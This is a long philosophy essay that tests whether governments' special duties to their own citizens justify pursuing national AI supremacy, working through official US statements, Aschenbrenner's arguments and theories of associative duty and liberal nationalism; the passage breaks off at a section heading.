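# Special Obligations to Compatriots as a Justification for National AI Supremacy

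## The argument from protecting citizens to AI supremacy

Most people think they owe more to their fellow citizens than to strangers abroad, and nearly every government acts accordingly. It taxes its residents to pay for schools, pensions and an army that mainly serve them, and sends a small share of the money overseas. Philosophers call these duties special obligations to compatriots. They disagree about where the duties come from and what they allow a state to do to everyone else. This disagreement now matters for technology policy because governments, above all that of the United States, say they must lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) to keep their own people safe and prosperous.

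### How governments and advocates put the claim

The best-known official version of the argument opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released that July under the heading "Winning the Race". President Donald Trump wrote there that national security required the United States to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He wrote that competitors were racing to exploit technologies that could shift the global balance of power, and that Americans had a future to secure. The White House added in the plan's opening lines that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in the White House (2025) announcement of the plan that winning was "non-negotiable" and that America had to stay the dominant force in AI to protect its economic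 and national security.

The plan grew out of an executive order of January 2025, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, Trump promised to strengthen the country's position as global leader in AI and to "secure a brighter future for all Americans". The words "all Americans" identify the people for whose sake the country is to lead.

In 2026 the administration changed some of its methods but kept the goal of AI dominance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts later policy with the hands-off approach of 2025, with some justification. In June 2026 Trump signed an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which sets up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It also lets developers voluntarily show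 their strongest models to the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. But Trump justified the order's cybersecurity work as good for "both our national security and our global AI dominance". A fact sheet from the same month, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promised "technological overmatch against every adversary" and said the president was delivering the benefits of AI leadership to the American people.

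Trump made still plainer statements in the autumn. At the United Nations on September 22, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), he said that America was leading China "by a lot", repeated his claim that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, and refused to "stifle growth". A week later, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. On October 4, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he gave a new federal task force the job of keeping America ahead of the world in "Super Intelligence". He wrote that the force "will protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans".

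Leopold Aschenbrenner had already made the case at much greater length in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, as a matter of national security in which "the United States must win". Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, which is a reason to read the essay with some care but has no bearing on whether its argument is sound. The chapter's account of Chinese AI is now dated, but its reasoning is still current, and much of the official language since 2024 follows it closely.

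China published its own plan three days after the American one. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI as an "international public good that benefits humanity" and calls for "global solidarity". It proposes that the leading AI countries set up joint laboratories and training programs with developing ones, with the United Nations as the main channel for this cooperation. It does not mention dominance. A newer plan of July 2026, summarized in the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), also emphasizes cooperation.

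Washington makes the argument from protecting citizens in public, while Beijing does not make it in these documents. The contrast is little evidence of what either government would do with a commanding lead, because Chinese officials presented both plans at an international conference to foreigners whose support they wanted, while the White House wrote mostly for Americans.

### Leadership, dominance and supremacy

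Officials use "leadership", "dominance" and "supremacy" interchangeably, though the differences are large. A country can be the "global leader" in AI with only a slight lead, while "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance is a far more ambitious goal. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described the July 2025 policy as one of achieving and maintaining "American global AI supremacy", which is probably the right term for it. AI supremacy is a lead in AI large enough that no other state can match or resist the leader.

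The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a second term, "decisive strategic advantage", in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state has this advantage when its superiority is sufficient for complete world domination. Supremacy concerns a state's position in one technology, whereas a decisive strategic advantage concerns everything the state could do with its power, however it got it. A country well behind in AI may still have nuclear weapons, a large army and the ability to refuse the leading country's demands. Aschenbrenner thinks that AI supremacy would quickly turn into a decisive strategic advantage, but other analysts dispute this. Trump claimed neither when he spoke of leading China "by a lot".

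### Duties, reasons and permissions

A general duty is one a person owes to everyone. For example, someone who walks past a lake where a child is drowning has a duty to help, whatever the child's nationality. A special duty is one a person owes only to people with whom they have a particular relation, as a debtor owes money to a lender. Many special duties come from a promise or contract. Others, which philosophers call associative duties, come from belonging to a relationship or group, such as a friendship or family. If citizens have special duties to each other, these seem mostly associative, since most people become citizens at birth without agreeing to anything.

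A separate distinction is between negative duties, which are duties not to harm, and positive duties, which are duties to help or provide. A government that refrains from bombing a foreign city keeps a negative duty it owes to everyone, while one that pays its citizens' pensions keeps a positive duty it owes only to them. Much of the dispute about AI depends on which kind of duty is involved. A state withholds help from its neighbors if it declines to share a medical AI system with them, but it harms them if it uses AI to switch off their power grid. Someone can accept that governments should do more good for their own people and still deny that they may do more harm to others for those people's sake.

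A related distinction is between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone. If a policy would prevent suffering, for example, anyone has a reason to favor it. An agent-relative reason can't be stated without referring to the person or group that has it. The French government has a reason to protect the French because they are its own citizens, and the government of Peru has no such reason. Agent-neutral reasons give everyone the same goal, while agent-relative reasons can bring people into conflict even when no one has made a mistake. Two parents on a sinking ship, for instance, may each have excellent reason to put their own child in the last seat of the lifeboat.

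Favoring compatriots can be either permitted or required. Parents are allowed, but not obliged, to pay for violin lessons when the money would do more good elsewhere, whereas they must feed their child. Similarly, a government may fund an Olympic team, but it must try to keep out an invading army. A permission to favor compatriots is easier to defend than a requirement, because it only depends on the foreigners who lose out having no decisive complaint. If there is a requirement, a government that held back would wrong its own people. Trump and Rubio are claiming a requirement when Trump speaks of a national security imperative and Rubio says that the race is non-negotiable.

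Citizenship is the legal status of belonging to a state, and compatriots are fellow citizens. On official forms "nationality" usually means the same thing as citizenship, but philosophers who write about nationalism use it to mean membership in a people with a shared identity, history and culture. In this sense the Kurds are a nation whose members hold Turkish, Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian citizenship, while the United Kingdom is one state whose citizens include Scottish, Welsh and English people. An argument based on shared culture may therefore cover some people who have no legal tie to the state and leave out others who pay its taxes. The American statements refer to "all Americans" and "the American people", without specifying which sense they mean. A duty of protection is most naturally read as covering citizens, plus at least some of the foreigners who live in the country and depend on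 the same police and army.

The official statements do not explain how a duty that citizens owe each other becomes a duty of their government, which is not a fellow citizen. A defender of the argument has to add either that the government acts on its citizens' behalf and so takes on their duties to each other, or that it has duties of its own because of the office it holds. These two accounts do not always have the same implications. For instance, a citizen can release a friend from a favor, but a defense minister can hardly decide that the citizens have released the ministry from defending them.

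### The five premises

None of the officials sets out the reasoning in steps. In order, it runs like this:

1. A government has special duties to protect its citizens.
2. A rival's decisive lead in AI would gravely threaten those citizens.
3. Only AI supremacy protects them adequately.
4. The duty to protect them outweighs the costs and risks to foreigners.
5. Pursuing supremacy does not endanger the citizens more than it protects them.

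The conclusion is that the government may pursue AI supremacy or, in the strong form of the argument, that it must.

The argument connects its premises with the principle that someone who has a duty to achieve an end also has a duty to take the only adequate means to it, unless the means burdens others too much or defeats the purpose. Premises 4 and 5 rule out these two exceptions. If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows, so a critic has to find fault with at least one of them.

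Hardly anyone rejects premise 1 outright, but it covers only protection, which is less than its users want. Rubio also wanted American dominance to "promote prosperity," but a duty to protect people from conquest or mass death does not automatically include a duty to make rich people richer, least of all at other people's expense. Anyone who wants to count the economic benefits needs a separate argument for them.

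Premise 2 is a claim about risk, and its more careful defenders treat it as one. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that, even with superintelligence, it might leave other countries alone. His case rests on what the party could do and on its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. This reasoning is sound in form, since governments insure against many things that will probably not happen. But defenders who count the small chance that the party would use superintelligence disastrously must also count the small chances of disaster that come from pursuing supremacy.

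The "only" in premise 3 needs its own defense, because a country can deny its rival a decisive lead without having one itself. Rough equality would do this, and so might a treaty or very good defenses. These alternatives aim at sufficient security, which is enough capability to protect citizens from grave threats without superiority over everyone else. Aschenbrenner concedes that leadership in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles is "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary", because a country can make up for falling behind in one weapon with strength in another. He treats superintelligence as the exception, and dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful because he thinks either side could break out of it too easily. Premise 3 therefore depends on a forecast about AI, and someone who thinks AI will turn out more like stealth aircraft has no reason to accept it.

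Premise 4 concerns foreigners, and official statements contain little about them. The White House did mention, in the June 2026 fact sheet, that AI can allow precise operations that minimize harm to civilians. That concerns how an army uses the technology once it has it, and leaves out how the pursuit itself could harm people in other countries, such as by denying them benefits that the leader holds back or exposing them to danger if a hurried project goes wrong. The premise also assumes that a large enough gain for citizens could always justify a loss to others. Someone who thinks that negative duties set fixed limits will reject that assumption.

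Premise 5 concerns only the citizens themselves, so even a government that cared nothing for foreigners would have to judge it correctly. Aschenbrenner's own essay warns that two rivals in a close race would feel forced to abandon caution for fear of the other getting there first, and that a two-year lead might leave a margin for safety but a two-month lead would not. If so, premise 5 could be true for a country while it is far ahead and become false once its rival catches up.

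A convinced nationalist can reject the argument by denying premise 2, 3 or 5, which are mostly about facts. The "may" version requires somewhat less than the "must" version. If pursuing supremacy did foreigners no harm, a government could be free to try for it even if it had other adequate ways to protect its people, just as it is free to fund an Olympic team. That freedom shrinks if the pursuit does foreigners real harm, because the harm is hard to justify when a gentler policy would have kept citizens safe. In practice, both versions depend on premise 3.

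### A different argument with the same conclusion

Some of the most prominent advocates of a lead in AI do not rely on special duties. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both argued that democracies should stay ahead because the world as a whole would be better off than under an authoritarian lead. This argument is impartial, since it gives a Nigerian's safety the same weight as an American's. Its reasons are also agent-neutral, so a Nigerian who accepts its factual claims has the same reason as an American to want the democracies to win. The argument from protecting citizens is partial because it gives Americans' interests extra weight in American policy on the grounds that they are Americans, and it gives a Nigerian no reason to want that policy to succeed.

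People who favor a national lead commonly appeal to benefits for everyone and benefits for their own country without separating them. Under the policy clause of the January 2025 order, which the Benton Institute reprinted, the United States is to enhance its global AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Human flourishing is a good for people anywhere, while the other two are goods for the United States.

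Aschenbrenner moves from national security to the interests of the whole world over several pages. He opens the chapter by saying that "we" owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence. Later he argues that a healthy lead for an alliance of democracies is the main hope, perhaps the only one, of getting the whole world through the arrival of superintelligence. America would use the lead to enforce safety rules everywhere and, in return, would help other countries with peaceful uses, as it did with nuclear technology. Even his defense of democracy is impartial in form. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he trusts free societies because they can find and correct their errors.

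Someone can reasonably hold both views, and if both are sound they support each other. But a speaker who mixes them can use each to avoid defending the other. When asked why an American life should count for more than an Indian one, the speaker can answer that an American lead is good for everybody, and when asked to show that it is, the speaker can appeal to a government's duty to its own citizens.

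The impartial and partial cases for an American lead can support different conclusions if the facts change. Suppose that a lead by another democracy, say Japan, would be just as good for the world. The impartial case for a specifically *American* lead would then disappear, but the partial case would be almost unaffected. Or suppose that leading made the United States a target, putting Americans in more danger and everyone else in less. The partial case would then fail on premise 5, though the impartial case would survive. The two arguments also have different implications for a country that has already won. A government that justified its lead by the good of humanity has to use that lead to benefit humanity, for example by slowing down to make its systems safe for people everywhere. If its only justification was protecting its citizens, it has no new obligations to the rest of the world.

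### Every state can make the partial argument

The five premises are about a government, its citizens and a rival, not the United States in particular, so any government, including China's, can make the same argument for itself. A Chinese official who wanted support for premise 2 could quote the American plan's "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, the promise of overmatch against every adversary, and Trump's boast at the United Nations about the size of the lead. If the argument is sound for Washington, it may well be sound for Beijing, and then each government would have a duty to seek a position that at most one of them can reach.

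This is consistent, because agent-relative reasons can conflict, as they do for the parents on the ship. But whoever relies on the partial argument loses the standing to blame a rival merely for trying to win. Most states have no chance of winning. A Danish government that accepted premise 3 would have to conclude that it cannot adequately protect Danes on its own and should attach itself to a country that might win. The American plan does mention victory for the United States *and its allies*. But Danes are not American citizens, so on the partial argument Washington has reason to protect them only as a means to protecting Americans, or under whatever general duties America has toward everyone.

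American defenders can reply that a democracy with supremacy would pose no grave threat to ordinary Chinese people, so premise 2 is true for the United States but false for China. That may be right, but it shifts the argument from what a government owes its own citizens to which government the rest of the world could trust with that much power. Citizens of rival countries will want better evidence of trustworthiness than the leading country's own assurance. Aschenbrenner, who very much wants America to win, expects that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it.

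## What grounds a duty to fellow citizens

The boldest defense of premise 1, that a government has special duties to protect its citizens, treats those duties as associative. On this view, simply being compatriots creates duties, as being someone's sister does, and the government takes on these duties on its citizens' behalf.

### Valuing a relationship

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains how a relationship could create duties. Suppose a woman values a friendship for its own sake, and not just because her friend drives her to work. When the friend falls ill, she sees a reason to visit him that she doesn't have for the stranger in the next bed. If she saw no such reason, it would be odd to say that she valued the friendship. Scheffler argues that to value a relationship in this way is to see it as a source of "reasons for action of a distinctive kind" (quoted in Abizadeh and Gilabert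 2008, *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*). He concludes that people who have good reason to value a relationship also have good reason to think it gives them special responsibilities.

The words "good reason" matter because a wife may value her marriage to a man who beats her, and Scheffler does not think that valuing it means she owes him loyalty. The question for compatriots is whether they have good reason to value their tie for its own sake, or only for the roads and pensions it brings.

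Strong feelings don't settle what grounds a duty to fellow citizens. In his 1994 lecture *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1995) observed that people can come to see duties in almost any group that matters to them, including clans, unions and gangs. Many people who never doubt what they owe their own families are unmoved, or even hostile, when others claim similar duties to a nation or religion.

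### The complaints of members and outsiders

Scheffler's lecture sets out two objections to associative duties, without endorsing either. The voluntarist objection, made on behalf of the people who would bear the duties, is that nobody can have special responsibilities she did nothing to acquire. On this view, someone born in Ohio who never chose to be an American owes other Americans nothing extra, let alone taxes for an AI program meant to keep them ahead of the world.

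Voluntarists hold that special duties must be chosen, and they often treat accepting benefits as a kind of agreement. Scheffler thinks this distorts how people understand their ties and would rule out some duties that hardly anyone wants to give up. Children choose neither their parents nor their siblings, so if unchosen duties are impossible, family duties disappear along with national ones. That is a serious drawback, though the voluntarist objection is stronger against a state, which can imprison people who refuse to pay.

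The distributive objection holds that special duties are unfair to outsiders. Scheffler imagines three people, A, B and C, who have no ties and owe each other the same. A and B then form a club, the In Group. If membership creates duties, A and B must now often put each other's interests ahead of C's. This weakens C's claims on them, but their claims on C are as strong as before, since C has no associates to put first. A and B thus gain a second advantage on top of the pleasures of membership. The unfairness is worse if they were richer than C to begin with. Forming a club with other poor people doesn't solve C's problem, because the rich will still favor each other and the poor will be able to rely only on other poor people.

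This example applies easily to citizens of an AI-rich state. In *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, the political theorist George Klosko (2009) gives national income per person in 2006 as $250 in Rwanda and almost $45,000 in the United States. Let A and B be Americans and C a Rwandan, and suppose that American AI systems can tutor children and diagnose diseases but can only serve a limited number of people at once. A duty to compatriots would require the US government to serve American schools and clinics first. Rwandans may have the same duty to each other, but they have no such systems to share. People lucky enough to be born in the richer country would therefore have both more wealth and a moral claim to further benefits.

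The objection is weaker when the good at stake is protection. A rich city facing an engineered plague needs protection as much as a poor one does, so a government that tries to stop the plague isn't giving its citizens a luxury. But AI supremacy raises a more serious version of the objection. In Scheffler's story, C only gets lower priority for help, but if A and B's country had AI supremacy, C's country would also lose the power to resist theirs.

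Some philosophers think the distributive objection fails altogether. In *Do Associative Duties Really Not Matter?*, Seth Lazar argues that duties are not a resource to share out fairly. The duty not to kill someone rests on the importance of that person's life, however duties are distributed overall. Not every loss is grounds for a grievance either, since a man whose rival wins the woman he loves is worse off but hasn't been wronged. Lazar also denies that people start with only general duties and acquire associative ones later, because they are born into families and communities as well as into the human race. These are good replies to the claim that the objection shows associative duties don't exist. They do less to justify a rich state's neglect of poor foreigners, because the two sides disagree about how much help those foreigners are entitled to.

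### Family or race

Two essays in a 1997 collection on the morality of nationalism discuss whether national partiality is more like parents favoring their own children, which nearly everyone approves of, or white people favoring other whites, which nearly everyone condemns.

Thomas Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, argues that people have reason to care specially about each other when they have done good together or suffered evil together. Examples are a couple who have raised children and nursed each other through illness, and prisoners who survived the same camp. Former members of a death squad also share a past, but having done evil together gives them no claim on each other's loyalty. The reason is stronger the more closely people were involved with each other and the more good they did. Family members are very closely involved. Fellow citizens mostly never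 meet, but together they may have built a health service or kept a democracy going, which is a great deal of good. National partiality therefore has a real basis, though a weaker one than family partiality. The members of a race have usually built nothing together as a race, although members of a persecuted race have suffered together.

Hurka's appeal to a shared past explains a lot with one idea, including why solidarity among the victims of racism seems different from racism. It fits the borders of citizenship less well. British and American veterans who fought the Nazis together have the kind of past Hurka describes, while someone who became an American last month has hardly any of it with other Americans, yet the government still has to protect her.

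In *The Limits of National Partiality*, Jeff McMahan thinks a nation is not much like either a family or a race, and examines the tie among its members directly. They differ from outsiders mainly in being alike in language, customs and values. Likeness can make people favor each other. McMahan cites experiments in which researchers told people that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. These people then favored the other overestimators, even when the researchers had made up the grouping. Nobody thinks that miscounting dots creates a moral bond, so the urge to favor people like oneself isn't evidence of one.

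Shared values are a more promising basis, but McMahan raises several objections. A "national character" is at best a statistical tendency. Many Americans care little for liberty and many Iranians care about it very much, so a reason to favor lovers of liberty would exclude some compatriots and include many foreigners. People also tend to admire their national character because their culture taught them to. And if the character really is admirable, everyone has a reason to favor those who have it, so the reason is agent-neutral rather than special to compatriots.

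McMahan thinks that shared values would not ground a duty to compatriots even if they matched national membership perfectly. If two philosophers both value rational argument, this may permit them to favor each other sometimes, but it can hardly oblige them to, because either could then escape the obligation by converting to mysticism. The same problem arises for politicians who say their country has to lead in AI because its people share a love of freedom. That shared value might permit some favoritism, but the strong form of the argument needs a duty to favor compatriots.

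Later in the essay McMahan grants that members of a nation do have special duties, on two other grounds, reciprocity and gratitude. People who benefit from the efforts of others in a common enterprise should do their part in return, and members of a nation cooperate constantly in politics, in the economy, and in keeping a culture alive. A nation also gives its members their language, much of their moral and artistic education, and the institutions that make a decent life possible. They owe it gratitude for this even if it is mediocre, just as people owe something to unremarkable parents. This debt is to the nation itself, and individual members benefit from it only indirectly. McMahan concludes that these are not really associative duties, because they come from benefits received and not from membership as such.

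The comparison with race can support partiality in weaker countries. In *Compatriot partiality and cosmopolitan justice*, Bascara (2015) takes the exception that most people make for oppressed groups and extends it to oppressed countries, whose people may favor each other as part of freeing themselves. She regards this as a temporary way to level the playing field. A poor country trying to build its own AI to avoid depending on foreign powers could appeal to her argument, but the country already ahead in AI could not.

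### What citizens build together

Other philosophers ground the duty in citizenship rather than nationality. In *Associative Duties and Global Justice* (2010), Jonathan Seglow points out that citizens vote, pay taxes, serve on juries and call the same police. Most of them are strangers, but their institutions connect them, as a large university connects its staff. Through these shared activities they can achieve two valuable things, a civic community in which everyone has full standing and a democracy in which they jointly decide how to live. On democracy, Seglow draws on Andrew Mason, whose *Special Obligations to Compatriots* (1997) also bases the duties on the value of citizenship itself. To sustain these goods, citizens have to provide each other with schools, health care and support in old age, and take some interest in public affairs.

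Such duties cover a naturalized citizen as fully as one whose family has lived in the country for centuries, and they don't depend on any national character. But the account works only to the extent that a state is a civic community. People in a dictatorship who have no say in government have much less of the relationship that is supposed to create the duty.

Klosko's version of the argument starts from security. National defense is a public good: an army that protects a country protects everyone in it, including people who paid nothing, and protecting one of them leaves no less for the rest. Defense, law and order, and public health also need the taxes and obedience of nearly the whole population, which only a state can enforce. Each citizen's chance of a bearable life therefore depends on the others doing their part. Klosko argues that fairness obliges people to contribute to such a good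 if it is worth the burden of providing it, indispensable to a satisfactory life, and fairly distributed. He replies to the voluntarist that this obligation rests on people's need for the good and doesn't require their consent, since no one can decline national defense.

Klosko then argues that since everyone has to contribute to security, everyone should have an equal say in what form it takes. Reasonable people disagree about whether a country needs a draft, bombers, or missiles in space. A real say requires some education and income, which is how Klosko gets from defense to the welfare state. A crash program to build superintelligence is one more disputed form of security. If Klosko is right, a government can't tell its citizens that its duty to them already requires such a program, because that duty includes giving them a say in the decision.

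Klosko's account is also the least tied to borders. People have these duties as fellow producers of protection, and for several centuries that has mostly meant fellow citizens of a state. Klosko accepts that if Americans could not be safe without NATO, they would have similar duties to people in other NATO countries, and that if global warming, disease or terrorism became dangerous enough to require worldwide cooperation, the duties could extend to everyone. If AI poses a danger that requires such cooperation because no country can keep it out alone, the best argument for putting compatriots first also supports duties to people in China.

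### Whether general duties always win

Reductionists doubt that any of these relationships is a basic source of duty. They hold that every duty is ultimately owed to people in general and that special duties are a convenient way of dividing the work, a view Robert Goodin has developed for states. McMahan finds this unbelievable in the case of parents. It is hard to imagine a mother thinking that her special responsibilities to her son are merely a matter of administrative efficiency, and that they would end if some other arrangement were better for children on the whole. The view is less absurd for citizenship. Many people would happily hand over national tasks to the European Union if it performed them better, which suggests that a good part of what compatriots owe each other is a division of labor.

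Abizadeh and Gilabert take a milder position. They accept that some relationships are valuable for their own sake and create duties that don't derive from any efficient arrangement. But they argue that these relationships are valuable because they are part of human well-being, and that everyone's well-being counts equally. They infer that a relationship can't create duties if its purpose is to wrong outsiders. When a decent relationship happens to conflict with outsiders' needs, people have to weigh the two. On this view, compatriots do have duties to each other, but only within the limits of what everyone is owed.

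Thomas Pogge sets a stricter limit. He holds that special relationships can add to what people owe their associates but can't reduce what they owe everyone else. If so, general duties override special ones whenever the two conflict. Lazar replies that this treats general duties as coming first and special duties as additions to them. Even if general duties did come first in time, that would prove little. People have duties to their parents before they have any to their children, but it doesn't follow that duties to parents always take priority.

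Niko Kolodny has tried to show that duties to associates and duties to everyone never conflict, at least over the distribution of resources. Suppose that A and B are associates, as are C and D, and that A has eight units of wealth while the others have none. If associates owe each other equality, A gives B four. But A and B also owe equality to everyone, so each passes on two, and all four people end up with two units. Favoring B first has made no difference. Lazar answers that this depends on what associates owe each other. Suppose A's duty is to make B as well off as possible. A then keeps a fair share of two and gives B six. B can't both give four back to A, to whom B has the same duty, and give two each to C and D.

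Lazar argues mainly from cases. A father whose teenage son needs constant care can't also campaign for the world's poor, and it isn't obvious that he should leave his son to do so. A father may steal food to keep his child from starving. A state may violate foreigners' privacy by spying on a belligerent power if that is the only way to protect its people. In the last two cases, a duty to associates seems to outweigh a negative duty to strangers, though the negative duty is fairly minor compared with the associates' interest at stake. Lazar needs only one sound example to refute the claim that general duties always outweigh special ones, and the case of the son who needs care probably provides it. The spying case is less clear because a neutral country could also be justified in spying on the belligerent power to save the same people, so a general duty to protect the innocent may be enough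 to justify the spying.

### Defending compatriots and making them dominant

Several accounts of what citizens owe each other support a duty of defense. People who have built something good together have reason to protect each other, gratitude to a nation gives its members reason to prevent its conquest, and Klosko's account makes mutual protection the center of the relationship. Shared traits are the only proposed ground that doesn't support the duty, because they create no duties.

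A duty to make one's nation dominant is harder to justify on these grounds. McMahan's duty of gratitude comes closest, because he says people have reason to strengthen their nation as well as preserve it. But people who owe their parents a great deal have to look after them in old age, and nobody thinks they also have to make them more powerful than everyone else. McMahan even suggests that members of a deficient nation may repay their debt by borrowing the virtues of other cultures. Klosko's duty to contribute covers goods that are indispensable to a satisfactory life, which most countries have provided without dominating anyone. Seglow addresses rank directly, writing that citizens have to achieve community and democracy where they live and that this does not involve "winning a race, as it were, against the other state".

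Jeremy Davis argues in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* that some relationships, including shared nationality, give people reasons to favor each other only in certain settings or with certain goods. Colleagues, for instance, should cover for each other at work, but a surgeon who moved a colleague up the waiting list for a kidney would be corrupt. If shared nationality is similar, compatriots can have strong claims to each other's protection without having a claim to every advantage their state could win.

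So a duty to make compatriots dominant would have to rest on the duty to defend them and the further claim that only supremacy will keep them safe. Even then, the duty would not justify every means. Scheffler notes that people usually think they should sacrifice more for associates than for strangers, and help associates first when they can't help everyone. The claim that they may also *harm* strangers more readily for an associate's sake is much more controversial. McMahan thinks a parent may save her own child instead of two others, but may not kill a child to get the organs that would save two of her own. He expects the restrictions on harming outsiders to be even stronger for members of a nation, whose tie to each other is weaker.

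## Liberal nationalism and the equal claims of other nations

Liberal nationalists hold that nations matter morally and may favor their own members, within limits set by individual rights and the equal claims of other nations. Most know that people doubt whether shared nationality creates duties, and they reply by describing what nations do for their members. Their view is a natural place to look for a defense of premise 4, that the duty to protect citizens outweighs the burdens and risks to foreigners.

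### What nations do for their members

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism*, nationalists of every kind believe that nations are real and valuable, that their members have special duties to each other, and that nations have a claim to govern themselves. Liberal nationalists add that a national identity must be open to revision, so that immigrants and minorities can come to share it.

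Belonging is central to *Liberal Nationalism* (1993), by the Israeli political theorist Yael Tamir. She treats a nation as a cultural community whose members believe they share a common fate, and she thinks people have a right to live within their culture. Lichtenberg (1996), in *How Liberal Can Nationalism Be?*, agrees that people need to belong. She writes that the language, customs, sounds and smells most people grew up with make them feel at home in the world, even if they admire another culture more. But she adds that people also belong to families, races and genders without having to achieve anything, so nations aren't the only groups that can meet this need.

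A more political benefit of shared nationality is trust. In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, a reply to the philosopher Nils Holtug, David Miller considers the objection that people never meet most of their compatriots. He argues that a shared identity lets millions of strangers commit to each other, and that this supports democracy and social justice. Governments have to work to produce such an identity. The cover Miller chose for an earlier book shows children in Alsace in 1918 learning to think of France, not Germany, as their homeland. He defends this kind of teaching only where every part of the community can help to debate and revise what the identity means. If he is right, people with a strong national identity should trust each other more and be more willing to pay taxes for the poor. The evidence so far is mixed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of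 Philosophy.

Tamir's later book, *Why Nationalism* (2019), is more about economics. She told an interviewer, Roell, in *The best books on Nationalism*, that a welfare state depends on a kind of contract, and "there is no contract unless there is a group". She thinks that after the Soviet Union fell, rich and educated people who could live anywhere stopped feeling bound to the poor of their own country, and that the rise of populism is partly a justified response. She writes that members of a nation come first "because we distribute what we have created together". The philosopher Michael Blake quotes this line in a mostly admiring review, also titled *Why Nationalism* (2020). He doubts that only nationalism can produce such solidarity, since Canadians think of their country as a project shared by several nations. He also thinks Tamir pays too little attention to racism.

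Tamir's argument is about how a country shares what it produces and has little to do with the country's rank. A government with a modest AI industry could honor the contract by spreading the gains widely, and even a world-leading industry would not fulfill it if a few owners kept everything.

Self-determination, a nation's control over its own affairs, is the benefit that matters most for AI supremacy. The simplest argument for it is that even kind outsiders tend to misjudge what a people wants. The philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman add that denying self-government to a group able to exercise it disrespects its members, as colonial rule did. Allen Buchanan objects that the majority governs each voter in a democracy, so she doesn't govern herself. Even if he is right, people can have good reason to prefer rule by a majority of their compatriots to rule by a foreign power.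 But no nation acts free of all outside pressure, so each can reasonably demand at most what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "an adequate measure" of self-determination.

### Miller's argument and its limits

Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, makes the case for national partiality in three steps:

1. A group gives rise to special duties if belonging to it is valuable in itself, if it is not founded on injustice, and if the duties are an integral part of the relationship.
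2. Nations meet these conditions.
3. So compatriots have special duties to each other, and some partiality toward them is justified.

Friendship easily meets all three conditions. A criminal gang or the Ku Klux Klan fails because it exists to commit injustice. Many nations have acted unjustly, but Miller's condition excludes only groups that are inherently unjust. Some critics think nations are inherently unjust because they always claim the right to keep outsiders, even those in desperate need, away from their territory's resources. Whether that is unjust depends on how much priority a nation may give its own members, so the critics can't assume an answer without begging the question.

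The claim that duties are integral to nationality is less obvious. Holtug thinks it would be obscene to ask two drowning children their nationality before deciding which one to save. Miller replies that sharing a nationality means more than sharing a taste for pickled herring. He thinks a Swede who rescues another Swede first does so because he recognizes someone he is committed to and who would follow a similar rule if their places were reversed. Miller does explain how nationality could involve duties when a shared taste does not, though many readers will side with Holtug about the children.

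According to Kirloskar-Steinbach (2001), Tamir thinks in *Liberal Nationalism* that people's obligations to their nation arise from membership alone and don't depend on the nation's moral worth. Miller's version is safer to apply to governments because under it nobody has a duty to a group whose purpose is to oppress others.

Even so, the three steps don't settle how much a government should favor its own people. Miklós (2009), in *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice*, objects that defenders of national partiality still have to show how the goods a nation produces for its members could override the claims of outsiders. Miller answers that these goods often can't. He balances duties to compatriots against two duties of global justice, which are to respect human rights and to deal fairly with other nations.

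He divides the duty to respect human rights into four duties that differ greatly in strength. The duty not to violate anyone's basic rights is negative, and a government must be strictly impartial in following it. It may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to bring large benefits to its own citizens. For instance, if cutting the power to a foreign city would leave its hospitals unable to function, a government couldn't justify doing so by pointing to the profits its own AI companies would make from a rival's delay. The duties to provide people with essential resources and to protect them from violations by others are positive, and a government may give its own people more weight when carrying them out. The duty to help foreigners when those responsible for them have failed to is the weakest, and it generally comes after social justice at home.

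Fairness between nations applies to matters such as trade and the environment. Miller thinks that it can conflict with justice at home and that there is no simple rule for deciding which should take priority, which makes his theory hard to apply. *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008), a critical article on his work, objects that he leaves unclear how strong the positive duties to foreigners are and who has to carry them out. The strict negative duty, which Miller is clear about, matters more for AI supremacy.

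Tamir holds that when members and strangers both need help, members come first unless the strangers' needs are "significantly more urgent". Kirloskar-Steinbach asks who should judge urgency, since a nation tends to see its own needs as pressing and can always say that another shortage is coming. The same problem would arise with AI, because a government that expects a new threat every year would never decide to put foreigners' needs first.

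### Only our nation, or every nation

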